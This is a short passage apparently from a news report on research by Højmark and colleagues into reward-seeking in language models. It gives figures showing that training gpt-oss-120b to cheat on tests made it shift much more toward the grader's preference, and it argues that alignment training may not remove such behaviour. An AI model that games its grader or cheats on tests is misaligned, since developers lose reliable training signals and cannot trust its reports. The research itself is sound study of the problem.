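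Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

The figures for o3 come from checkpoints without safety training, so the released model may behave differently. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard alignment training would remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns a high reward on each new training example, so the training does not push it to change how it chooses.
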